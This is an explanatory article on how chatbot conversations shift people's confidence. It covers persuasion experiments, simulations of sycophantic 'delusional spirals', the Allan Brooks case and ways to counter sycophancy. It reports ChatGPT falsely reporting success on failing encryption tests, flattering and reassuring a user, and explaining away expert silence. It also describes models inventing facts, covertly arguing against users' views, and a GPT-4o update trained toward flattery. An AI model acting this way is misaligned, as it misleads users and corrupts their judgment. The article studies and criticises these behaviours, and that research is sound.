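An AI can also lower people's confidence by arguing against them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in *Science* in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A version of GPT-4 summarised the theory in a statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The AI then argued against the theory, responding to their reasons, and they rated their confidence again. It fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which are large effects. Many psychologists had thought brief arguments could hardly change such beliefs.

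Later trials have mostly found smaller effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

The AI in the original experiments was knowledgeable, polite, long-winded and apparently neutral, and any of these qualities might have explained its success. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested them separately. In the first of two new experiments, 1,290 people talked to versions of the AI that each differed from the original in one respect:

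| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| People know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Of the changes tested, only removing the facts and arguments clearly weakened the AI's effect on people's belief in conspiracies. The other changes may have had smaller effects, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people trust a model's answers more, but length does not seem to explain why the AI changed people's minds here, because shortening its replies did not clearly weaken the effect.

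In the second experiment, 903 people either had a full conversation with GPT-5.2, read a single message from it that responded to their reasons, or chatted with it about something unrelated. Their confidence fell by 14.6, 11.8 and 1.4 points respectively, so a single message produced most of the drop seen with a full conversation. Among people who had the full conversation, average confidence fell from 80.5% to 65.9%. On average they still thought their theory was more likely true than false, and fewer than a quarter of them changed sides.

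Tailoring facts to the person may reduce conspiracy beliefs more than just listing the facts does. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations with a model soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief in a cover-up by about seven points in each case compared with an irrelevant chat. Compared with a plain list of information, they lowered it by three points in the Trump case, which could be due to chance, and by six in the Kirk case.

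In all these experiments, researchers instructed the AI to argue against the theory. An AI instructed to argue for a theory can raise belief in it, as the earlier experiments on promoting conspiracies showed. The two effects were not quite equal in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), where 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. When the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and another copy of the model corrected the false claims, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

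### Ordinary chatbots and politics

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether chatbots moderate political views without instructions to do so. Three quarters of its 4,088 American participants discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models of 2025, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. The researchers used these polls as a standard for good influence on opinion.

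The chats and the polls tended to move opinion in the same direction on the same proposals. This suggests that people were responding to reasons, not just to each model's bias. But the polls made people's opinions more alike, and the chats did not. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, though the rise could be due to chance when compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the chats.

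This could be consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's findings, because a chatbot could bring the average views of opposed groups closer together while spreading individual opinions further apart. Suppose two supporters of a policy rate it 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and two opponents rate it 3. After talking to a chatbot, the supporters rate it 10 and 3, and the opponents rate it 0 and 7. The group averages are now 6.5 and 3.5, so the gap between them has shrunk from 4 points to 3, but two of the four people have moved to the ends of the scale.

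Two findings about what chatbots write also seem to conflict, but could both be right. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how the main chatbots shape political conversations. He reports that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots moved toward the views of simulated users. If a user is at 9 out of 10, and a chatbot that would normally answer at 5 answers her at 7, it has moved toward her but is still more moderate than she is. In the discounting model, this is the situation in which even a trusting user becomes more moderate.

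### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what the chatbots were told to do. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots reliably made attitudes more extreme only when the chatbots were told to agree. Researchers can also design a chatbot to moderate people's views. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a Democrat or a Republican who either disagreed with people from the same party or agreed with people from the other one.

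Whether sycophancy appears to polarise people also depends on the comparison. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic of two chatbots than with the other. Comparison with a group that had no chat showed that the more sycophantic chatbot had only failed to bring people together. Without that group, Conlon and Schwardmann could easily have concluded that sycophancy polarises people. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found in quarrels could likewise be a failure to bring people together.

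Chatbots may also moderate newly formed opinions more easily than settled convictions, such as views on gun control. Participants in the decision experiment had usually first seen the problem a minute earlier, so almost anything the chatbot told them could be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity.

But strength of conviction can't be the whole explanation, because people were about 80% sure of their conspiracy theories and still became less certain. Even those who called the theory very important to their worldview lowered their confidence by about eight points after conversations that contained evidence. The result may depend more on whether the chatbot has strong facts against the user's view and mentions them. Many such facts exist for most conspiracy theories. On gun control or remote work, a chatbot can find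 good facts for either side, so its choice of which to mention matters more.

All of these experiments directed people to a particular subject, so they may exaggerate the effect of chatbots in daily life. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people their own chatbot for several months. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. The subject never came up for four in ten of the people with that version. The same limit should apply to accidental flattery about politics, since people seldom discuss politics with chatbots. It applies less to the manager, because she brought up remote work herself.

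Her hunch is recent and fairly weak, like the leanings in the decision experiment, so an ordinary chatbot might well moderate it if she asked for help with a decision. But she asked it to develop her view. The baseline chatbot moderated users' leanings more in conversations where more of its considerations went against the user. A page written to support her hunch may contain no opposing considerations, whereas even the more sycophantic chatbot devoted 23% of its considerations to the other side.

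Her page was also much longer than anything the participants read. The baseline chatbot's replies averaged fewer than 40 words. When the researchers removed the instruction to be brief, the first replies grew to 84 words and remained about as one-sided, but no participants saw them. The experiment therefore can't show how people react when a chatbot turns their leaning into a full page of argument.

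## Long conversations and supposed discoveries

Most of these experiments gave people a few minutes with a chatbot, and the manager stopped after one page. Some users talk to one for hours a day over several weeks, with each reply building on the one before. A few have become certain that they had broken the world's encryption or unified physics. Researchers know about such conversations mainly from simulations and reports of individual cases.

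### A simulated conversation

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and three co-authors simulated a user who is choosing between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Like the user in Batista and Griffiths's theory, she reasons perfectly. She starts at 50%, and each round of the conversation has four steps:

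1. She tells the chatbot which claim she favours. If she is 70% sure of a claim, she names it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two new facts, which might be the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true claim and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the claim she has just named, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
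4. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

Each conversation lasted 100 rounds. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, simulated 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

A fact that supports a claim is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (3/5 ÷ 2/5). Each supporting fact therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5. She starts with odds of 1. After she hears eleven more supporting facts than opposing ones, her odds are about 86 and she is 98.9% sure. A twelfth raises her odds to 130 and her confidence to 99.2%, past the threshold. The manager, who starts at 60%, would need only eleven more supporting facts than opposing ones.

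With an impartial chatbot, users rarely become certain of the false claim. The facts support the true claim over the false one by three to two, so the chance that the false claim ever gets twelve facts ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even in an endless conversation. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became certain of the false claim and half became certain of the true one, and both groups had equally bad reasons for their certainty.

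As in Batista and Griffiths's theory, the damage comes partly from a feedback loop, because each confirmation makes the user more likely to state the same claim again. Chandra and colleagues tested this by simulating a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some people, but at every level it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did.

In the simulation, even the worst chatbot misled only half of the users, and users who started out more confident of the truth were less likely to end up certain of the false claim. These results don't support the claim in United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism.

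### True facts and warned users

The researchers then tried two remedies, restricting the chatbot to true facts and simulating a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often.

| Can the chatbot invent facts? | Does the user know of the bias? | False certainty, compared with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Higher once 10% of replies are sycophantic, rising to half of all conversations |
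| No | No | Higher from 10%, but less common than when the chatbot can invent facts |
| Yes | Yes | Slightly higher between 10% and 50%, then falling |
| No | Yes | Slightly higher from 20% upward |

A chatbot limited to the truth can still mislead by choosing which facts to report. Suppose a user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, and every reply is sycophantic. Today's headlines report that a study found no link with autism and that one child had a severe reaction to a flu shot. Both are true, but the chatbot mentions only the child. If each fact has a 40% chance of supporting her false view, an impartial chatbot would give her a supporting fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that chooses between two facts can give her one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Most of the evidence she hears would then support her false view, and her confidence in it would pass 99% after about 43 rounds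 on average.

Warning the user helps a great deal. When nearly every reply flatters her with made-up facts, she soon notices and stops listening. Flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts, so the truthful chatbot was more dangerous for the warned user. Even so, across all levels of sycophancy, she can become 99% sure of the false claim in only about 1% of conversations. This is because she knows exactly how the chatbot picks its facts and starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, and someone who understands her source correctly is well calibrated on average.

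Real users who have read a warning know much less than she does, and not all of them become sceptical. In the studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery discounted it, while others thought it was valid or even welcomed it.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user has no other source of information, which affects the result. If the woman who fears vaccines also got one unbiased fact from elsewhere, such as a newspaper, for every fact from the truthful but sycophantic chatbot, she would still drift toward the false claim but would take about 150 rounds to reach 99% confidence in it. With two outside facts per round, she would drift toward the truth.

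The simulation also leaves out memory. Every round brings new facts, whereas a real chatbot often repeats itself in different words. A user who remembered hearing the claim before would give the repetition no weight, but the illusory truth effect suggests that repetition might make the claim feel truer. Real chatbots also draw on everything said earlier in the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues simulated the user's beliefs and the chatbot's behaviour amplifying each other.

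The simulated user also has no wish for either claim to be true. Stanford HAI cites the researcher Jared Moore as saying that the hallmarks of delusional spirals include encouragement of grandeur, affectionate language and the user's belief that the AI is sentient. These all give people a reason to keep talking, even though none of them is evidence about vaccines or mathematics.

Finally, the claim never changes, whereas an idea usually grows when a chatbot elaborates it. The manager might go from "remote work slows handovers" to an estimate of the cost, then to a theory of why her company is losing customers, and then to a plan for reorganising it. Each step makes the whole more detailed and less likely to be entirely right. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being correct when all the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are correct is about 35%. She may feel surer at the tenth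 step than at the first, because the steps fit together.

### Allan Brooks's new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, spent about 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about what he came to believe was a mathematical breakthrough. He later gave the transcript to the *New York Times*, whose account appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT had written more than a million.

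The conversation began with a question about pi. Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It turned his vague idea that numbers might change over time into a framework called chronoarithmics, then applied the framework to logistics, encryption, levitation and talking to animals. It also wrote programs to test the framework on encryption. These made little progress, but ChatGPT reported success.

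Brooks had not finished high school and couldn't tell that the results were fake. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, said that it mixed the technical and everyday meanings of terms. He also thought the problem was partly the look of the replies, because long, polished answers in numbered lists seem rigorous.

Brooks did have doubts, and he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. It reassured him each time. Suppose he had started out thinking his theory had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and had treated each answer as weak but independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Fifty such answers would have made him 90% sure. But like the several versions of the manager's page, the answers all came from one source, which would probably have reassured him whether or not the theory worked.

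He also wrote to security experts and government agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician at an American agency who asked for proof. ChatGPT told him the others were silent because his findings were so serious. This can't be right. If replies from impressed experts would have supported the theory, then by the law of conservation of expected evidence, their silence had to count at least a little against it.

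When Brooks sought a second opinion, the answer depended heavily on how he asked. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he first put the theory to Google's Gemini in a leading way, and Gemini answered that if it were viable, he would be a modern Einstein. That answer gave no evidence that the theory was viable, but ChatGPT agreed with the compliment and Brooks was comforted. A week or so later, he described the situation neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked how likely the discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. Brooks then passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that none of it was true.

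When the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the conversation and asked for the next reply, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Starting a new conversation seems to have mattered more than switching to another company's chatbot, although the reporters tested only single replies.

It is harder to say how much of Brooks's certainty ChatGPT caused. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. His own therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Several friends also encouraged him. But the transcript does show what he was responding to. Milton reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's own tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They classed 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering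 agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique.

### How many cases, and what they can show

Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group, had documented almost 300 cases of people who became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations, and that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", but the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* notes that the term is not a clinical diagnosis.

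We can't estimate how common the problem is from these counts. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 300 cases would be fewer than one in two million, but most people with such an experience have probably never heard of the group. The group also campaigns and supports litigation, and it now employs Brooks, who is suing OpenAI. AI companies could count cases more completely because they have the conversations. But according to a Santa Clara University article about chatbot psychosis, Adler has warned that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

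Even an exact count wouldn't show what the chatbots caused. People who are already becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the mania. Research has not gone far in separating cause from effect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on invented cases. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that chatbots amplify delusions by mirroring the user's language, personalising their replies and validating what the user says without testing it against reality. They present this as a research framework with hypotheses that still need testing.

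The best-known cases also involve older models, and newer models may behave differently. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model pushed back.

The cases are more informative about how such beliefs end. Joe Alary, another Ontario man, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI system that he thought was leading him to a unified theory of physics. Milton reports that he hired programmers, who opened his files and found only meaningless blocks of code. According to Michigan Public (2026), a man named James was still convinced that he needed to rescue his chatbot when he read the newspaper story about Brooks and recognised himself in it. Both men, like Brooks, lost their belief after learning something from outside the conversation.

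### False beliefs built together

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler thinks it is misleading to picture these users as people who received false information. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and the things or people they rely on. For example, a couple who reminisce about a holiday may produce a memory that neither had alone. If both misremember the holiday, each may become surer of the error because the other agrees.

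In Osler's view, a chatbot can be a tool that stores and develops the user's thoughts, like a notebook, while also seeming like another person who shares them. People often check what is real by asking whether others see it too, and a chatbot's agreement can feel like that confirmation even to someone who knows the chatbot isn't a person.

Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it had said that it was impressed and that his plan was viable. Chail was psychotic, and Osler notes that people with delusions often don't act on them. She suggests that the chatbot's agreement may have made his belief real enough to act on, but calls this speculative.

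The argument is more useful for ordinary cases, where it doesn't depend on the theory of distributed cognition. Osler told Claude that her mother was hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault and asked how to retrieve it. Claude accepted the story and offered advice. Osler doubts that better fact-checking will solve this, because no chatbot can look up what happened in a family or a relationship. Similarly, the manager's chatbot had never seen her team, so if she remembered the two worst handovers and forgot twenty good ones, every page it wrote would build on her selective memory.

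### Can a model recognise a good research idea?

Brooks wanted an expert opinion and asked a chatbot instead. Scientists increasingly do this too. Messeri and Crockett worry about illusions of understanding in AI-assisted research, and this worry would be less serious if models were good judges of ideas.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time.

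The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than guessing, and the other models were within the range of chance. These included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while lacking wisdom.

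If a model picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time, its choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as one fact in the simulated conversation. That choice should raise a researcher's confidence in the chosen proposal from 50% to 60%. If the model is right 77% of the time, the ratio is about 3.3 and her confidence should rise to 77%.

A model's approval of the user's own idea is probably worth even less. The models in this test had no user to please, yet they still made two mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. If a researcher asks a chatbot to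 develop her idea and then judge the result, it may approve the result because it answers her question well, even if the question was a poor one.

These scores should be read with caution. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that came from different questions. The correct answers are researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded, and before the discussions the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. Perhaps neither people nor models can judge such ideas well in advance, in which case approval from either should leave a researcher unsure.

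### Discoveries that others could check

AI now makes real discoveries, including in mathematics, where other people can often check a result without trusting the model that produced it. The simplest such result is a counterexample, a single exception that shows a general claim is false.

Terence Tao, who had seen nothing of value in Brooks's formulas, wrote about this result in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). He noted that it was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify it, a mathematician can compute the determinant, confirm that it is constant, and show that two different inputs give the same output, so no rule can reverse the process.

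A verified counterexample disproves a conjecture, even if it came from a model that failed a thousand times first and would have praised any idea the user brought to it. The quality of the prose doesn't matter either. Brooks, for example, had pages of structured argument for a false theory.

Brooks also had what looked like tests, but ChatGPT wrote them, interpreted them and told him that he had passed. A test is informative only if an idea can fail it and the chatbot can't rewrite the result. Anthropic relied on such a test in a 2026 project in which AI agents proposed methods for correcting faults in other models and trained models with them. A benchmark measured whether each fix worked. Models can therefore contribute useful research ideas even if they are poor at recognising them, provided that something else identifies which ideas work. However, a fix can pass a benchmark and still fail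 in ways that the benchmark doesn't measure.

Real discoveries also make false ones harder to dismiss. In 2025, Gemini could reject Brooks's claim simply because it was so improbable that an amateur and a chatbot had transformed mathematics. Such a claim is still very unlikely to be true, but it is no longer absurd to think that a chatbot might find something experts had missed, so people have more reason to check the details. Checking a counterexample may take minutes, but to check her hunch about remote work, the manager would need months of output figures and a fair comparison with teams that stayed in the office.

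## What keeps confidence in line with the evidence

The manager can't collect months of figures for every opinion she holds, but she can use a chatbot in ways that make her less likely to overrate its answers. In her case, she told the chatbot her view, it wrote a fuller version, that version was weak evidence, and she treated it as strong evidence. Each remedy changes one of these four things.

### Leaving the view out of the question

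A chatbot can't build its answer around an opinion the user hasn't revealed. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies on leading questions, with 9,906 people. Those who thought caffeine was healthy were somewhat more likely to search for its benefits, and those who thought it harmful were more likely to search for its risks. Few people did this on purpose. When they chose their own food or drink to look up, only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

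In one study, 774 people read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The researchers assigned the queries at random, so both groups should have started with similar opinions. Afterwards their opinions differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, crime and gas prices, although ChatGPT's replies also mentioned the other side.

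Chatbots are also less sycophantic when people ask a question instead of stating an opinion. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into statements of the same opinion. Three models' replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than their replies to the questions, which scored close to zero. The gap is partly automatic, since a question contains no opinion to agree with. But having a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering also reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

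Some wordings seem neutral but still encourage agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the models. Sounding unsure didn't help. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". (Part of that gap may arise because agreeing with "maybe" only means that Luna might be better, which could be true of either name.) Dubois and colleagues found that presenting the opinion as someone else's, by changing "I believe" to "the user believes", reduced sycophancy only slightly.

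A neutral question doesn't erase a person's prior opinion. In another of Leung and Urminsky's studies, a one-point difference in people's opinions of caffeine before a search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards if they used their own search terms, and 0.55 if they all searched for both benefits and risks. A neutral question may also leave out details the chatbot needs. If the manager says nothing about her team, the chatbot can give her only a general answer, but if she describes the team by its two worst handovers, she reveals her opinion.

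### Getting the best case for the other side

If she wants arguments, she can ask for the best case that remote work lowers productivity in one conversation and the best case that it raises productivity in another. In a single conversation, the first case could affect the second, because models give weight to whatever is already in the conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that models moved toward a false claim in the prompt whether it came from the user or from someone else, and that they moved about as much when the prompt said the user would never see the answer.

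The chatbot can nearly always write a good page for each side, so the manager learns something only if one side's best evidence is much better than the other's. But she has to judge that herself, and the students who argued with GPT-4.5 could not tell true answers from false ones on the questions they knew least about.

In the closest test of this remedy, Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave several perspectives in one answer of about the same length. People who got the broader answers viewed ageing more favourably afterwards, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and found the answers just as useful. The study measured people's views but not their confidence in them, and it can't show which group was closer to the truth.

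People can also consider opposing possibilities without a chatbot. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases come from people failing to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair, both when they weighed evidence on a social issue and when they tested an impression of someone's personality. The manager could ask herself whether she would have found the page convincing if evidence of the same quality had pointed to higher productivity.

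Experts can also benefit from considering counterarguments. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number someone has suggested. Experts who listed arguments against the suggested number were less influenced by it.

### Can a weak objection make her surer?

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) records tactics that chatbot users recommend, such as asking "What am I overlooking?" A chatbot will probably raise some objection whether or not the user is right, so users learn little from getting one, though they may learn something from how good it is.

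Suppose a user is 60% confident in her view and asks a chatbot to criticise it. The chatbot searches hard and finds a serious objection 80% of the time if she is wrong and 50% of the time if she is right. Otherwise it gives a feeble one. A feeble objection is then 2.5 times as likely if she is right (50% against 20%), so getting one should raise her confidence to 79%. Now suppose the chatbot softens its criticism, so that she gets a feeble objection 90% of the time whether she is right or wrong. A feeble objection is then no evidence for her view, and she should stay at 60%. If she can't tell which chatbot she is using, mild criticism could easily make her too confident.

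There is little direct evidence that weak counterarguments make people surer of their views. Song cites a study of debating chatbots in which persuasive language encouraged people to reflect, while combative language led them to reinforce their own counterarguments. However, when Costello and colleagues had an AI argue against conspiracy theories without facts or evidence, belief still fell slightly on average. So arguments without evidence don't usually strengthen belief, at least in conspiracy theories. But some people may have become surer, and people who start out 80% sure have less room to rise than the manager does.

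### Noticing the rise

The remedies so far change what she reads, while others are meant to change how she reacts to it. The simplest of these is to write down her confidence, say 60%, before she starts. This probably won't stop the number from rising. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the slider showed people their earlier rating while they chose a new one, and they still changed it in 78% of cases. But with a written figure, she can see that her confidence has risen by, say, 15 points and ask which sentence on the page justified the increase.

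She should also write down, step by step, how she thinks remote work reduces output, since explaining exposes gaps that listing reasons does not. A dated note would also show later which ideas were hers. People in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues often claimed the AI's ideas as their own a week later. But she may feel committed to what she wrote and resist a good reason to change her mind.

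Designers can build some caution into the chatbot. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and others in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on an AI's wrong answers. In Wu and colleagues' own later study, people moved less toward hedged answers than toward neutral ones. But the AI was always right about the factual claims, so hedging on those could only make people less likely to accept a correct answer. Steyvers and his co-authors showed with older models that hedges are useful when they match how likely the model is to be right.

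Readers may also misunderstand what a chatbot's confidence means. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes interviews in which people held several conflicting ideas about this, sometimes within one interview. One person took high confidence as a sign that the system had already checked its answer.

The manager's mistake was about where the page came from. A hedge such as "I'm not sure that remote work lowers productivity" would tell her only about the claim. A note such as "You asked for one side, and the other side would fill a page too" would address her mistake more directly. It would need testing, though, because warnings helped the simulated users in the vaccine example but not the people who wrote with slanted suggestions.

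Asking people to think works somewhat better than warning them. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Half of them first had to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had searched for the opposite. The gap between the two search groups was about half as large for them (0.87 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.67 for the rest). Telling people to search a second time did not help, although that study had only 130 participants. Paying people for accuracy can also make them more careful, as it did in the film quiz, but the manager has no such incentive to be right about remote work unless a decision depends on it.

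### Training models to agree less

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

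OpenAI's usual tests of a new version of GPT‑4o looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Afterwards the company began adding such tests and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training and the standing instructions that the model receives. The episode suggests that users' approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because sycophancy consists partly in pleasing users.

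Models still agree too readily in some settings. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested medical questions and found a sycophancy rate of 16.6% on epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% on other subjects. Sycophancy varied more from question to question than from model to model, so the manager could learn little from a chatbot's overall score about how it will treat her views on remote work.

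Training can also reduce one form of agreement without reducing another. In five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time, newer versions tended to agree less when the user added "right?" to a basic question. But the models that most clearly resisted "right?" were no less agreeable when the user said she had already made her choice. They may have learned to react to that phrase rather than to leading questions in general.

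Making a model harder to sway can also make it less responsive to good evidence, such as real output figures if the manager had them. Shapira and colleagues gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer that differed from the model's own and was right in half the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rates were 98% and 27%. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept good sources.

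The manager asked for a one-sided page, so better training would help her more if it led the model to add opposing arguments without being asked.

### When a chatbot disagrees too much

A chatbot that objected to everything would be no more informative than one that always agreed, and it could talk users out of well-founded beliefs. GPT-4.5 often talked students into false answers, even on questions where they had been confident.

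Participants also found the accuracy-first chatbot tested by Naveed and Fain less satisfying than the default. But Leung and Urminsky's participants found broad answers as useful as narrow ones. Perhaps people mind being told they are wrong more than they mind reading the other side. If so, developers could make answers broader without making users much less satisfied. Broader answers aren't always better, though. Someone who asks for the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need several perspectives, and on a question such as where Barack Obama was born, a search for other views may turn up falsehoods.

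People may trust a critical chatbot less, but they don't necessarily dismiss what it says. In Song's experiment with 83 people, the chatbot that always disagreed earned less trust than the others but shifted opinions more. Believers in conspiracy theories also lowered their confidence when they knew that the AI would try to change their minds. However, such conversations may not make people better judges the next time, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that they built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

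### The remote-work question, asked well

Suppose the manager starts again. She narrows her claim to her own team's output, then writes down her confidence in it, 60%, and an explanation of how slow handovers reduce output. She turns off the chatbot's memory and starts a new conversation for each question. Before she reads an answer, she estimates how likely each possible answer would be if her claim were true and if it were false. The probabilities below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others.

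| What she asks or does | What she finds | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "How does remote work affect the output of office teams, and how good is the evidence?" | The chatbot calls the evidence mixed | 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83 | 56% |
| Asks "What is the best evidence that remote work lowers a team's output?" and, separately, the same question with "raises" | Two persuasive pages | 1 | 56% |
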